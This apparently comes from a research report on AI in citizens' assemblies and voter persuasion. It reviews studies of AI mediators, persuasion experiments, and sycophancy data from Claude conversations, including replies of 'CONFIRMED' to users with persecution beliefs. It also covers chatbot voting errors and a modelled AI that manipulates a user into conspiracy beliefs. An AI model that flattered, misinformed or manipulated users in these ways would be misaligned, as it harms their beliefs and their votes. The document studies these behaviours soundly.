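To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as the mediator. The mediators had some training and could earn a bonus for each of their statements that the group preferred. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time and the human's 44 percent. The mediators were not professionals and could not revise their drafts after criticism. The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words to the humans' 105, though members still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no difference in how fairly the machine and the humans summarized people's opinions.

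The criticisms helped. At the end of a round, participants chose the revised statement over the first one 64 to 68 percent of the time. To test whether people simply liked whatever they saw last, the researchers ran another experiment with 245 participants, in which a machine that had not seen the criticisms wrote some of the second-round drafts. The groups ranked those drafts lower.

Members' views also moved closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement by subtracting the share of a group on one side of a question from the share on the other, so a group that splits four to one scores 60. The average score rose by about eight points. In the first of three main cohorts, the share of groups that were unanimous rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent. Another 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without any group statement, and their agreement did not change. Groups also showed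 some sign of convergence when a human mediator's statement had won, so having a shared text to react to may matter more than who writes it.

On average, the statements reflected minority opinions fairly well. Where groups disagreed at the start, the minority made up 29 percent of members, and a statistical analysis of the wording estimated the weight of their opinions at 0.29 in the first statement and 0.36 in the revised one. Even so, people more often moved towards the majority, which grew in 29 to 32 percent of rounds, while the minority grew in 20 to 26 percent. Chooi and colleagues add that an average weight does not protect a particular minority in a particular group.

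The closest test to the assisted dying case was a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to match the British population. They met online for an hour a week over three weeks and discussed nine issues, without the expert testimony that a real assembly would hear. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60 to 75 percent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 percent. Opinions on Brexit did not change.

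A change like the one on asylum would be enough to reverse an assembly's advice. Tessler and colleagues tested whether the machine's statements leaned more towards yes or no than the group's own opinions did, and found no clear link between this slant and the changes. A statement can also influence people through what it emphasizes or leaves out, which this test could miss.

The machine does not check facts either. If most members wrongly believed that doctors can predict the week a patient will die, the group statement could repeat the error in more polished wording.

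Some critics object to the aim of consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that a system built to maximize consensus may work against deliberation, and that Habermas never wanted people to steer their discussions towards consensus. Palomo Hernández has examined the norms and values that the designers built into the machine. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can record a disagreement, and that people may endorse it because they think the process was fair. For the assembly, an accurate account of why its members disagree about patients who feel they are a burden might be more useful than a vague sentence they could all sign.

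### AI in live discussions

The Habermas Machine keeps people apart, but other researchers have put a language model into the conversation. For *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 879 people in groups of three divide real money among charities after five-minute text chats. In the larger of their two studies, some chats had no facilitator, some had an AI that summarized the discussion, and some had an AI that stepped in when it detected a problem, such as people agreeing without giving reasons.

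The AI facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, perhaps because agreement was already high. Participants still preferred having one, often because they felt it included everybody. But the researchers found that turns were as unevenly distributed as before, and that people took slightly fewer of them.

The facilitators did affect where the money went. One charity, the Global Fund for Women, received 5.5 percentage points less with the facilitator that stepped in and 3.8 points less with the one that summarized. Parisi and colleagues found no instruction that explained this. Based on the transcripts, they suspect that the AI made unusual proposals look more official by repeating them in its summaries. They had not designed the studies to measure effects on single charities, so the exact figures need to be replicated, but the mechanism is ordinary. If one member of the assembly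 suggests a waiting period of 90 days and the AI puts that number in its summary, the rest of the discussion may focus on that number.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had 4,500 people judge AI summaries of public opinions and found that the summaries tended to under-represent minority positions. This seems to conflict with the results for the Habermas Machine, but that system includes a vote and a round of criticism, which a plain summary lacks.

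An AI can take the minority's side more directly. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (Gilardi, 2025) reports two experiments in which a chatbot introduced arguments that nobody in a chatroom had made. This widened the range of arguments, even when people knew the bot was an AI. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment with 96 people in which an AI that produced counterarguments made discussions more balanced and more satisfying. When the AI instead passed on messages from members in the minority, those members took part more but felt less safe and less satisfied. People with unpopular views may welcome an AI raising those views but still dislike having it speak for them.

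AI representatives could save people time by deliberating for them, but they may reach consensus more often than the people would. *Habermolt* (2026) notes that even with an AI mediator, participants have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops, and it describes a system in which AI representatives deliberate on their users' behalf. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, took 100 human groups that had discussed a logic puzzle and gave each person's starting answer to an AI agent. In the two comparisons that best matched the people with the agents, the simulated groups reached full consensus 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the human groups, and their consensus did not indicate whether they had the right answer.

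### Finding agreement across groups with Polis

Polis, an open-source website that dates from 2012, leaves all the writing to people. Participants post short comments and vote agree, disagree or pass on each other's. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) explain in *Polis* that the software puts the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each comment. It then reduces the table to a two-dimensional map on which people who vote alike are close together, and divides the people on it into two to five opinion groups.

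For every comment, Polis estimates how likely a member of each group is to agree, and multiplies the estimates. Each estimate is the number of agreements in the group plus one, divided by the number of votes in the group plus two. Suppose a conversation about assisted dying has a group of 80 supporters and a group of 20 opponents, and everyone votes. One comment says that doctors should be free to help any patient who asks, and 72 supporters and two opponents agree with it. The estimates are 0.89 and 0.14, so it scores 0.12. Another says that no patient should choose death because pain relief is unavailable, and 48 supporters and 12 opponents agree. The estimates are 0.60 and 0.59, so it scores 0.35. Polis ranks the second comment higher, although only 60 people agree with it and 74 agree with the first.

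This protects the groups the software finds, but not a minority whose members are scattered among them, as Chooi and colleagues point out. Polis also can't combine two comments into a better one. The organizers can post the first comments and remove others, which gives them some control over the agenda.

### A short list of statements

A third design uses several statements, because one may not be enough. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) have a language model write a short list in which every sizable body of opinion has its own statement.

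If five statements are to represent 100 people, each should represent 20 of them. The model looks for a statement that a group of 20 people would all rate highly, scoring each candidate by the lowest rating it would get from the 20 people who like it most. The process adds the highest-scoring statement to the list, sets those 20 people aside, and repeats with the remaining 80.

Fish and colleagues prove that the finished list is proportional in an exact sense. Suppose people rate statements from 0 to 6. The list would be unfair if at least 20 people all rated the same statement 5 or higher, but each was left with a statement they rated below 5. This can't happen, at 5 or at any other rating. Consider the first round in which the process set aside a member of such a group. The whole group was still waiting when that round began, so at least 20 of the people waiting rated the same statement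 5 or higher. The process picks the statement whose twentieth-highest rating among the people waiting is highest, so all 20 people it set aside in that round must have rated the chosen statement 5 or higher. One of them belonged to the group, so not every member was left with a statement they rated below 5.

The proof assumes that the model always finds the best possible statement and predicts everyone's ratings perfectly. GPT-4o's predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on the seven-point scale, and it put pairs of ratings in the right order 86.7 percent of the time. *Generative Social Choice* (2025), a sequel with the same main title, proves an approximate version of the guarantee for models that make errors, and lets the organizer limit the total length of the list.

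Fish and colleagues tried the process on American opinions about abortion. They drew five statements from the answers of 100 people, then showed the statements to 100 others and matched each of these new participants with one. Eighty-four of the new participants said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally," and only one felt less than well represented.

A list like this could give the public a fair picture of what the assembly thinks about assisted dying, but the assembly's members would still have to vote on whether to recommend a yes or a no.

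### Use in public decisions

Polis has the longest record in government. Taiwan used it for questions such as how to regulate Uber and Airbnb and how to respond when people share sexual images without consent. Small and colleagues, several of whom worked for the organizations behind Polis, report that Polis has directly affected legislation. The software organized the public's votes, and the government still made the laws. All this happened before language models could write usable drafts.

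*Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026), a July report from the research institute DemocracyNext, describes a more recent use of AI by assemblies in Japan. They used Cartographer, a tool from the group Plural Reality. After an expert has spoken and answered questions, each member works alone with the tool, which asks what she thinks and what she does not yet understand. The answers then appear on a screen at each table, and the members discuss them. The AI drafts no recommendation, so the conclusions remain the members' own. Cartographer works much like the chatbot in the trial by Li and colleagues. The report covers how members prepared, and is not evidence that the tool changed their recommendations or how any authority acted on them.

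Chwalisz and colleagues write that organizers elsewhere are experimenting with AI for transcription, translation, summaries and learning materials. These uses also leave the decision with people, though the summaries deserve the same scrutiny as those in the charity experiment.

### Capture by people with strong views and money

Ian Shapiro, a political scientist at Yale, thinks organized deliberation is a mistake even without AI. He argues in *Collusion in Restraint of Democracy* (2017) that deliberation requires good faith and that nobody can design an institution to produce it. Rules that reward agreement give power to anyone willing to withhold it. A jury that must be unanimous may examine all the evidence carefully, or it may give in to a stubborn juror who can stay longer than the others. In politics, the people best placed to hold out are those with intense preferences and plenty of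 money.

It isn't clear why anyone should listen to a deliberative body that can only advise, but people with leverage will try to take over one that can make decisions. Shapiro's example is the British House of Lords, which he thinks deliberated best after it lost most of its powers in 1911. He would rather have two strong parties argue in public over what they will do in government.

The Habermas Machine removes some of the leverage that worries Shapiro. The group can finish without everyone's agreement, so a holdout can't demand concessions in exchange for agreeing. Members write in private, which makes it harder to wear the others down. The election counts how members rank the drafts, not how strongly they feel, which is close to Shapiro's view that democratic rules should reflect how many people want something. Because organizers choose an assembly by lot, a campaign can't fill it with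 volunteers.

The round of criticism is the weak point, because revised statements gave minorities more than their proportional weight, so a member could exaggerate her objections to pull the next draft her way. Participants in an experiment have little reason to do this, but a member with strong convictions about euthanasia would have one, and her AI assistant could help her write the objections. Tessler and colleagues say that users must be prepared to contribute in good faith, but Shapiro says nobody can count on that. A fair vote among drafts also cannot stop a rich campaign from influencing which experts the members hear.

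In the assisted dying case, an assembly gives advice before a binding referendum. By Shapiro's reasoning, the assembly should deliberate well because it has no power, but voters may ignore its advice. If the advice had legal force, voters could not ignore it, but the assembly would be less likely to deliberate well. Shapiro would not be satisfied with the referendum either, because people who care intensely about a single issue are more likely to vote.

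### Whether members get better or worse at deliberating

DemocracyNext supports citizens' assemblies, and its worry about AI is almost the opposite of Shapiro's. Chwalisz and colleagues accept that AI could make assemblies cheaper and faster, but argue that much of an assembly's value lies in the work its members do. They say the abilities involved weaken without use, as muscles do. They list seven, including reasoning with evidence, listening and giving reasons, tolerating conflict, and moving from one's own opinion to a shared judgment.

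They assess a tool by asking what the members can still do together without it, using the same distinction between complementary and competitive tools as Bhatia and colleagues. When a tool translates or transcribes, the members lose nothing they would have learned from. When it writes a first summary, they lose a little, but they can take the summary apart and improve it. They lose a great deal when someone gives the transcripts to a language model and presents the result as what the group said, because working out what they have in common is the deliberation. Some practitioners describe the effect as a "layer of plastic wrap" between people and their own conclusions.

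By this standard, the Habermas Machine does badly. Its users practice writing an opinion and criticizing a text, but they never have to face someone who disagrees. A user who opposes assisted dying, for example, would read a balanced paragraph about patients in pain instead of hearing another member of the group describe her father's last month of life.

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* concedes that private mediation gives people little chance to build trust and empathy, but argues that they may also be more honest in private, and that a face-to-face meeting leaves out nearly everyone the decision will affect. It proposes splitting 1,000 residents into 100 virtual tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the results in stages, with the statements open to inspection at each one. In surveys after the Habermas Machine experiments, participants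 often said they had learned about other viewpoints. This evidence is self-reported, and people in the charity experiment felt more included than they were.

Chwalisz and colleagues acknowledge that few of these tools have been tested empirically, so they mostly reason about whether each is likely to strengthen or weaken people's skills. They also allow that a tool can replace one skill and make room for another, as a calculator does. They find the hardest case to be an AI that helps an assembly reach a better recommendation, which the members understand but could not have produced themselves, and they offer no general answer to it. An organizer could at least check whether the help had weakened the members' own ability to deliberate by giving them a new question without AI and comparing their discussion with that of an assembly that had worked without AI from the start.

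## How much AI assistance changes people's conclusions

An AI that drafts statements for the citizens' assembly, or asks a voter questions at home, can affect both how well people reason about assisted dying and what they conclude. Steering means any systematic effect an assistant has on which conclusion people reach, whether or not anyone intends it.

An assistant could steer the voter who nursed her father in several ways. It could tell her about patients who died peacefully under another country's law and leave out those who felt pushed into it, or include both but put the frightening cases first. It could describe the bill as a matter of dignity or of killing. If she writes to her local newspaper, it could suggest sentences that she accepts because they save her time. It could make thirty claims in ten minutes, more than she can check. It could also agree with whatever she already thinks,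 or get something wrong.

In most of the large experiments, researchers told an AI to persuade people, whereas the assistants in Christiano's proposal are supposed to help them. The experiments therefore probably overstate how much an assistant that is only trying to be useful would change people's conclusions.

### Early experiments on advice and wording

*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) reported one of the first results, a few months after ChatGPT's release. ChatGPT gave inconsistent advice on moral questions, but the advice still changed participants' judgments, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. Participants also underestimated how much the advice had influenced them.

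If a chatbot recommends yes to one voter and no to the next, the effects may cancel out across the country, but each voter's opinion would still depend partly on which answer she happened to get. She might not notice this influence, so a survey that asks people whether an AI has swayed them will tend to miss some of it.

*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports two follow-up studies, with 1,925 people in total, in which ChatGPT's advice affected decisions about as much as an expert's did. Some decisions were harder to influence, particularly those based on negative emotions. The voter's view of assisted dying comes partly from grief, so a chatbot's recommendation might influence her less than it would influence someone who had never watched a parent die.

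In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some participants had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to suggest wording favoring one side. According to 500 independent judges, these participants' posts leaned towards the assistant's side. Their own answers in a survey after the writing task also leaned that way, but the experiment could not show whether the change lasted.

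A different writing assistant did not change people's policy positions. In a randomized trial reported in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave one person in each heated political chat an AI that suggested messages, which the person could accept, edit or ignore. The partners of people with the AI rated the conversations more highly, and both sides became more willing to let opponents express their views. The two results are consistent if suggested wording changes opinions mainly when it takes a side. If so, an assembly member who wants help phrasing her objection has less reason to worry about a tool that edits her wording than about one that suggests what to object to.

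### The volume of claims

By 2025, researchers had good evidence that text from a language model could shift people's political views. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reported this effect in three experiments with 4,829 people, even on polarized questions such as a ban on assault weapons. Researchers knew less about what made some AI systems more persuasive than others.

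The largest study of this question is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which *Science* later published. Across three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK rated their agreement with a statement about a political issue from 0 to 100, talked for about nine minutes with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them, and then rated the statement again.

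The average conversation moved people 9.4 points towards the model's position, compared with people who had no such conversation. This is the average change in agreement, not the percentage of people who changed sides. A month later, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained. At that rate, a nine-point shift would shrink to between three and four points.

Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave the models one of eight sets of instructions. The most effective set, which told the model to present many facts and much evidence, moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. Each extra checkable claim in a conversation went with about 0.3 points more persuasion. That figure is a correlation, but most of the changes that made a model more persuasive also led it to make more claims. When told to use information, a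 version of GPT-4o from March 2025 made more than 25 claims per conversation, or about one every 20 seconds in a conversation of average length.

Across all the experiments, 81 percent of the models' claims were accurate, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were less accurate when told to use information. For the same version of GPT-4o, 62 percent of claims were accurate with that instruction, compared with 78 percent with other instructions. For GPT-4.5, the corresponding figures were 56 and 70 percent in one experiment, and 72 and 82 percent in another.

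The false claims don't seem to have caused the persuasion. Telling a Llama model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. Among conversations with the same total number of claims, those with more false claims were also no more persuasive. A plausible explanation for the false claims is that a model pushed to produce more facts runs out of reliable ones.

Fact-checking would therefore not remove the effect. If the voter's assistant gave her 25 true claims in favor of the bill and none against it, she might move just as far. The experiments can't separate the effect of the number of claims from the effect of which facts were chosen, because every model argued for one side and used facts that supported it. An assistant that offered the same number of claims for both sides might move people much less, or move them in different directions.

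Training also mattered, in some cases more than model size. In a direct comparison, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were thought to be the same size. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that using ten times as much computing power in training adds only about 1.6 points. A routine update could therefore change how persuasive an assistant is without any announcement of the change.

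The researchers also made a small open model more persuasive without retraining it. At each turn, the model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and a second model picked the one it predicted would change the person's mind most. This raised the small model's effect from about six points to about nine, roughly the level of the older GPT-4o.

Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that an AI combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points on average, and 26.5 points if they had disagreed at the start. Almost 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate. But participants were paid, and the researchers doubt that many people would choose to have long, fact-heavy political arguments with an AI in ordinary life. A voter preparing for a referendum on a subject she cares about may be an exception.

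### Framing, personal tailoring and order

In the same experiments, models were told to use moral reframing or deep canvassing, and both worked less well than plain information or a simple instruction to be persuasive. Moral reframing means arguing for a position in terms of values the listener already holds. For example, a model might present the assisted dying bill to a religious voter as an act of mercy. In deep canvassing, the canvasser asks about people's experiences and listens without judging.

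These results concern framing used as a deliberate tactic. They provide little evidence about the effect of an assistant that always writes "assisted suicide" where another writes "assisted dying." A voter who used one of these assistants for months might pick up its phrase without ever hearing an argument for it.

Personal tailoring also had only a small effect. The researchers gave some models a participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and trained others on data that also included details such as age and party. Tailoring added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that customized messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

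The two studies had different results on whether conversation persuades people more than a static message does. Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for interactive messages. In the larger study, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the advantage was 52 percent. The larger sample is a reason to give the second result more weight, though the models also had room to make many more claims in a conversation than in a 200-word message.

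Hackenburg and colleagues gave their models nothing comparable to what Forethought's coach would know about its user, so their study doesn't show that personal knowledge is harmless.

How much an AI changes people's conclusions also depends on what they believe about it. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT tried over three rounds of conversation to talk people out of misconceptions about economics. It was less persuasive when they perceived it as politically biased. Suspicion gives people some protection against an AI's influence, but in this case it made them less likely to correct their mistakes.

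The evidence that the order of arguments affects people's conclusions is much weaker. The large trials varied the models, their training and their instructions, but not whether people heard the arguments for or against a proposal first. Even an assistant that takes no side has to present one argument first, so the effect of order would be worth testing with balanced material.

### AI compared with expert persuaders

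Newer AI models are more persuasive than highly skilled human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared human persuaders with models that included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders ranged from members of the public to debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, researched them in advance and could win bonuses of up to £1,000.

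| Human persuaders | How far they moved people (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During the coaching, the debaters practiced against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. Afterward, they made 54 percent more checkable claims per conversation, but their improvement in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance.

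A further test showed that the AI's lead came from the length and speed of its replies. The debaters had written about 54 words per reply and taken about 95 seconds over each, while the AI had written 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers made the AI write about 51 words and wait about 92 seconds, it was exactly as persuasive as the coached debaters. This fits the earlier finding about the volume of claims. But these debaters were some of the best in the world and had done about 16 hours of paid preparation, so limiting an AI campaigner to short replies would weaken it without making it harmless.

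Among people who initially opposed the position, 48 percent supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent for the different groups of human persuaders. The AI's advantage was larger with people who knew little about the issue. That is a concern for a referendum on a medical question, since few voters will have read a study of palliative care.

The effect extended to behavior. The AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children. But all the conversations were in writing, so the canvassers could not use their voices or faces, which they normally rely on heavily. The results don't show how an AI would compare with a neighbor talking to someone in person.

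### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter its user, can make a person more certain of her opinion without changing it. The voter might go from a tentative yes to a firm one without learning anything about the bill. An experiment that measures how far people move towards a fixed position can easily miss this effect.

Developers have partly created the problem because they often train models on people's ratings of replies, and people may rate a reply highly when it agrees with them. *Who's in Charge?* points out that these ratings also reflect what someone likes at the moment, which may differ from what serves her later.

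That study, led by researchers at Anthropic, covers 1.5 million conversations with the company's model Claude from a week in December 2025. Claude also graded the conversations on whether they could lead users to believe something false, hand over their value judgments to the AI, or let it make value-laden decisions for them. On a test set, more than 95 percent of Claude's grades were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale.

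Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, 100 million conversations a day would include 76,000 with such a risk. The other two kinds were rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations.

Milder cases were much more common on personal and social subjects. The combined rate of moderate and severe cases was about 8 percent for relationships and lifestyle, about 5 percent for both healthcare and society and culture, and below 1 percent for software development. A conversation about assisted dying would fall under healthcare or society and culture, where the rates are high.

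Claude most often contributed to false beliefs by flattering users and agreeing with them, and it seldom invented facts. Typically, users arrived with a belief, asked Claude to confirm it, and built on it after Claude did. In the worst conversations, Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED" when people who believed that someone was persecuting them described everyday coincidences.

These figures mostly measure risk, because the researchers saw one conversation at a time and usually could not tell what a person did next. Signs that a user had adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048 percent of conversations, and signs that a user had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018 percent. The researchers found no confirmed case of the AI distorting someone's value judgments, but a person affected this way may never realize it, or may not go back and tell the chatbot.

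In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate, those that put the user at moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were also above average when users had come to believe something false. They were well below average when users had acted on the AI's advice in ways that conflicted with their values, often because those users had already expressed regret. Users apparently objected when they noticed the harm, but those with a new false belief didn't notice it.

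The share of rated conversations that were risky rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether the models, the users or the users' willingness to confide had changed. They also tested a model that Anthropic had trained to score replies on how helpful, honest and harmless they were. On 360 prompts designed to invite bad answers, choosing replies by its scores didn't make risky ones much more or less common, so this kind of training may not make sycophancy worse but can't be relied on to fix it.

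These ratings seem to conflict with the study by Park and colleagues, whose participants most often chose the dissenting advisor. They may have done so because they saw all three advisors side by side and could see what an agreeable answer left out. Someone talking to a single chatbot can't make that comparison.

### AI that people ask for help

Everyday political conversations with AI look little like persuasion experiments. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) analyzed real conversations and found that seeking information, writing and processing documents made up 89.5 percent of users' political messages. Users usually wanted help, often with practical tasks such as dealing with public services, and relatively few wanted to argue.

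Evidence about this kind of use is more reassuring. The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* describes randomized trials in which 2,858 people in the UK used either a chatbot or a search engine to research immigration, climate change, criminal justice and vaccines. Participants rated how strongly they believed true and false claims about these political issues before and after their research. Belief in the true claims rose and belief in the false ones fell, and the changes were almost exactly the same size with the chatbot as with the search engine.

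This held even when the researchers told the chatbot to be more persuasive, which seems to conflict with the loss of accuracy in the 2025 persuasion experiments. But those experiments counted false claims in what the AI wrote, while this study tested what people believed about a fixed list of claims after doing their own research. A chatbot could make several errors that the list didn't cover.

The amount people learn from an assistant also doesn't determine what they conclude. Two voters could learn the same number of true facts about assisted dying from different assistants and vote in opposite ways because they learned different facts.

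Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes an experiment that came closer to measuring votes. The researchers tested an AI voter guide with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas during the 2024 election. The guide drew its information from Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan reference site on elections. People who used it chose candidates closer to their own policy preferences. They also felt less hostile towards the other party and were more likely to say they would vote.

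The guide changed people's conclusions, but towards choices that fit what they already wanted. This differs from a campaign's influence, although both would appear as a change in votes. A guide can also do this more easily for candidates than for moral questions. A voter who knows her views on taxes can compare them with a candidate's record, but someone still working out what she thinks about assisted dying has no settled preference for the guide to match.

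Helpful AI can also steer people by accident, as the facilitators seem to have done in the charity experiment by Parisi and colleagues. An assistant trying to help may affect each person less than one trying to persuade, but it will have far more conversations.

### Voting questions and wrong answers in 2026

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) summarizes a poll of 2,140 adults by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, conducted in September 2026, before the American midterm elections that November. Twenty-one percent said they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or a ballot issue, 12 percent to find out how to vote, and 10 percent to decide whom to vote for.

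A Pew survey of 5,273 adults in October found a lower figure, with 8 percent using chatbots to find information about the elections (*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information*, 2026). Question wording may partly explain the gap, since AP-NORC also counted people who only planned to use AI. Neither survey measures indirect use. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) notes that journalists, campaigns and election officials increasingly rely on language models, so a voter can get an AI's answer without opening a chatbot.

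The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven chatbots, which McQue (2026) covered for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that in October, 13.9 percent of answers about voting logistics were wrong or out of date, and 5.9 percent contained errors that could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline.

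Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to one in three voting questions, Copilot to one in four, and ChatGPT to one in ten. Claude once gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the testers did part of their work through a developer interface. The testers said they had compared this interface with the ordinary website and found similar results.

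An error like this can affect the result without changing anyone's opinion. A voter could spend months considering assisted dying, reach a careful decision, and then miss the deadline to register because of it.

The testers also asked about criticisms made by candidates' opponents, and the chatbots generally used less trustworthy sources for these answers. So which facts the user got depended partly on how they phrased the question. A voter who asks what is wrong with the assisted dying bill might get worse sources than one who asks what it would do.

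In a separate test, NPR asked five chatbots whom to vote for in New York races. All five refused at first. After two or three prompts, usually including a claim that the user was in a hurry, four listed candidates for users who had described themselves as liberal or conservative. OpenAI objected that such a test does not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. Anthropic reported that users asked Claude whom or what to vote for in about 0.01 percent of American conversations in a week in September.

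Few people ask an AI outright how to vote, but more ask it about the issues, and a small shift in votes can decide a close referendum. Suppose a tenth of voters consult assistants about assisted dying, the assistants' answers all slightly favour yes, and one in ten of these people switch from no to yes as a result. That would move one percent of all voters, enough to turn a defeat by 49.5 to 50.5 percent into a victory by the same margin. If different assistants favoured different sides, many of these changes would cancel out, so the danger is greatest in a country where most people use the same assistant.

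## Whether an assistant can avoid steering

A developer worried about tipping a close referendum could not build a useful assistant that has no effect on what its users conclude. To help a voter think about an assisted dying bill, the assistant has to choose which argument to give first, how many to give, and when to stop. If it refuses to discuss the bill, she will rely on newspapers and the two campaigns, and she may vote differently than she would have with its help.

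### How the order of arguments can decide the outcome

A toy model shows how much a person's final view could depend on the order of the arguments alone. Suppose her support for the bill is a number from 0 (firmly against) to 1 (firmly for), and she starts at 0.5. She will hear four arguments, placed on the same scale: two for the bill, at 0.7 and 0.9, and two against it, at 0.3 and 0.1. If an argument is within 0.3 of her current view, she moves halfway towards it. If it is further away, she finds it too extreme and ignores it.

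If the assistant starts with the argument at 0.7, she moves to 0.6. The argument at 0.9 is now exactly 0.3 away, so she moves to 0.75. Both opposing arguments are then too far away to move her.

| Order of arguments | Her view after each one | Final view |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.9, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.3, 0.1, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.4, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7, 0.3, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.45, 0.45, 0.45 | 0.45 |
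| 0.3, 0.7, 0.1, 0.9 | 0.4, 0.55, 0.55, 0.55 | 0.55 |

She hears the same balanced set of arguments every time, but she ends up supporting the bill in two cases and opposing it in the others. Going over the arguments again makes this worse. A second round in the first order takes her from 0.75 to about 0.81.

Alternating between the sides shrinks the gap between the possible endings from 0.5 to 0.1, though the assistant still has to choose which side goes first. It could also shuffle the arguments separately for each voter. Every order has a mirror image, so the average voter would end at 0.5 and the assistant would not push the country toward either side. But some voters would end up on opposite sides because they heard the arguments in different orders.

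Someone who waited for all four arguments and then averaged them would end at 0.5 whatever order they came in. Firth's ideal observer, who holds every fact in mind at once, could do this. But her conclusion would still depend on which arguments the assistant included, and a fifth one at 0.9 would raise her average to 0.58.

These numbers are invented, and researchers have hardly measured order effects in conversations with AI. The rule that people ignore distant arguments is also doubtful. In the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI changed people's views most when they disagreed at the start. So the model shows that a balanced set of arguments doesn't guarantee a neutral result, but it is little help in estimating how large the effect is in practice.

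### Influence compared with doing nothing

Measuring influence requires some idea of what would have happened without it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, compare an AI with one that does nothing. In their model, a person's state of mind (her preferences, beliefs and emotions) determines how she scores each of the AI's actions, and it can change with or without the AI. The AI influences her if it makes some paths her state of mind could take more or less likely than they would be if it did nothing.

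Every good teacher influences her students under this definition, which does not distinguish good influence from bad. The voter's assistant influences her if she learns from it that her father would not have qualified under the bill, and this changes how she feels about the law.

To show why steering is hard to judge, Carroll and colleagues imagine Bob, whose AI can turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob scores the first dose of conspiracy content at minus 100, but it converts him, and he scores each later dose at plus 100. The total is zero after two doses and plus 100 after three. An AI that maximizes the sum of the scores Bob gives at each step will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

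The same numbers could fit both this case, which looks like plain manipulation, and that of a man who hates his first swimming lesson and loves every later one. Carroll and colleagues point out that changing the story without changing the mathematics can change whether the influence seems bad. A formula that uses only the scores therefore cannot distinguish the two cases.

They then compare eight goals a designer might give the AI, and find a fault in each.

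| What the AI tries to satisfy | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The user's preferences at each moment | It may turn her into someone easier to satisfy |
| Her preferences at the end | Any change is a success if she ends up pleased |
| Her preferences at the start | It may keep her from changing her mind |
| The preferences she would have developed without the AI | It cannot help her improve on them, and may still influence her badly |
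| Her preferences at each moment, but without affecting how they develop | It often has to do nothing |
| Her preferences about the next step only | It is less capable, and can still influence her |
| One set of preferences that somebody has chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose the set |
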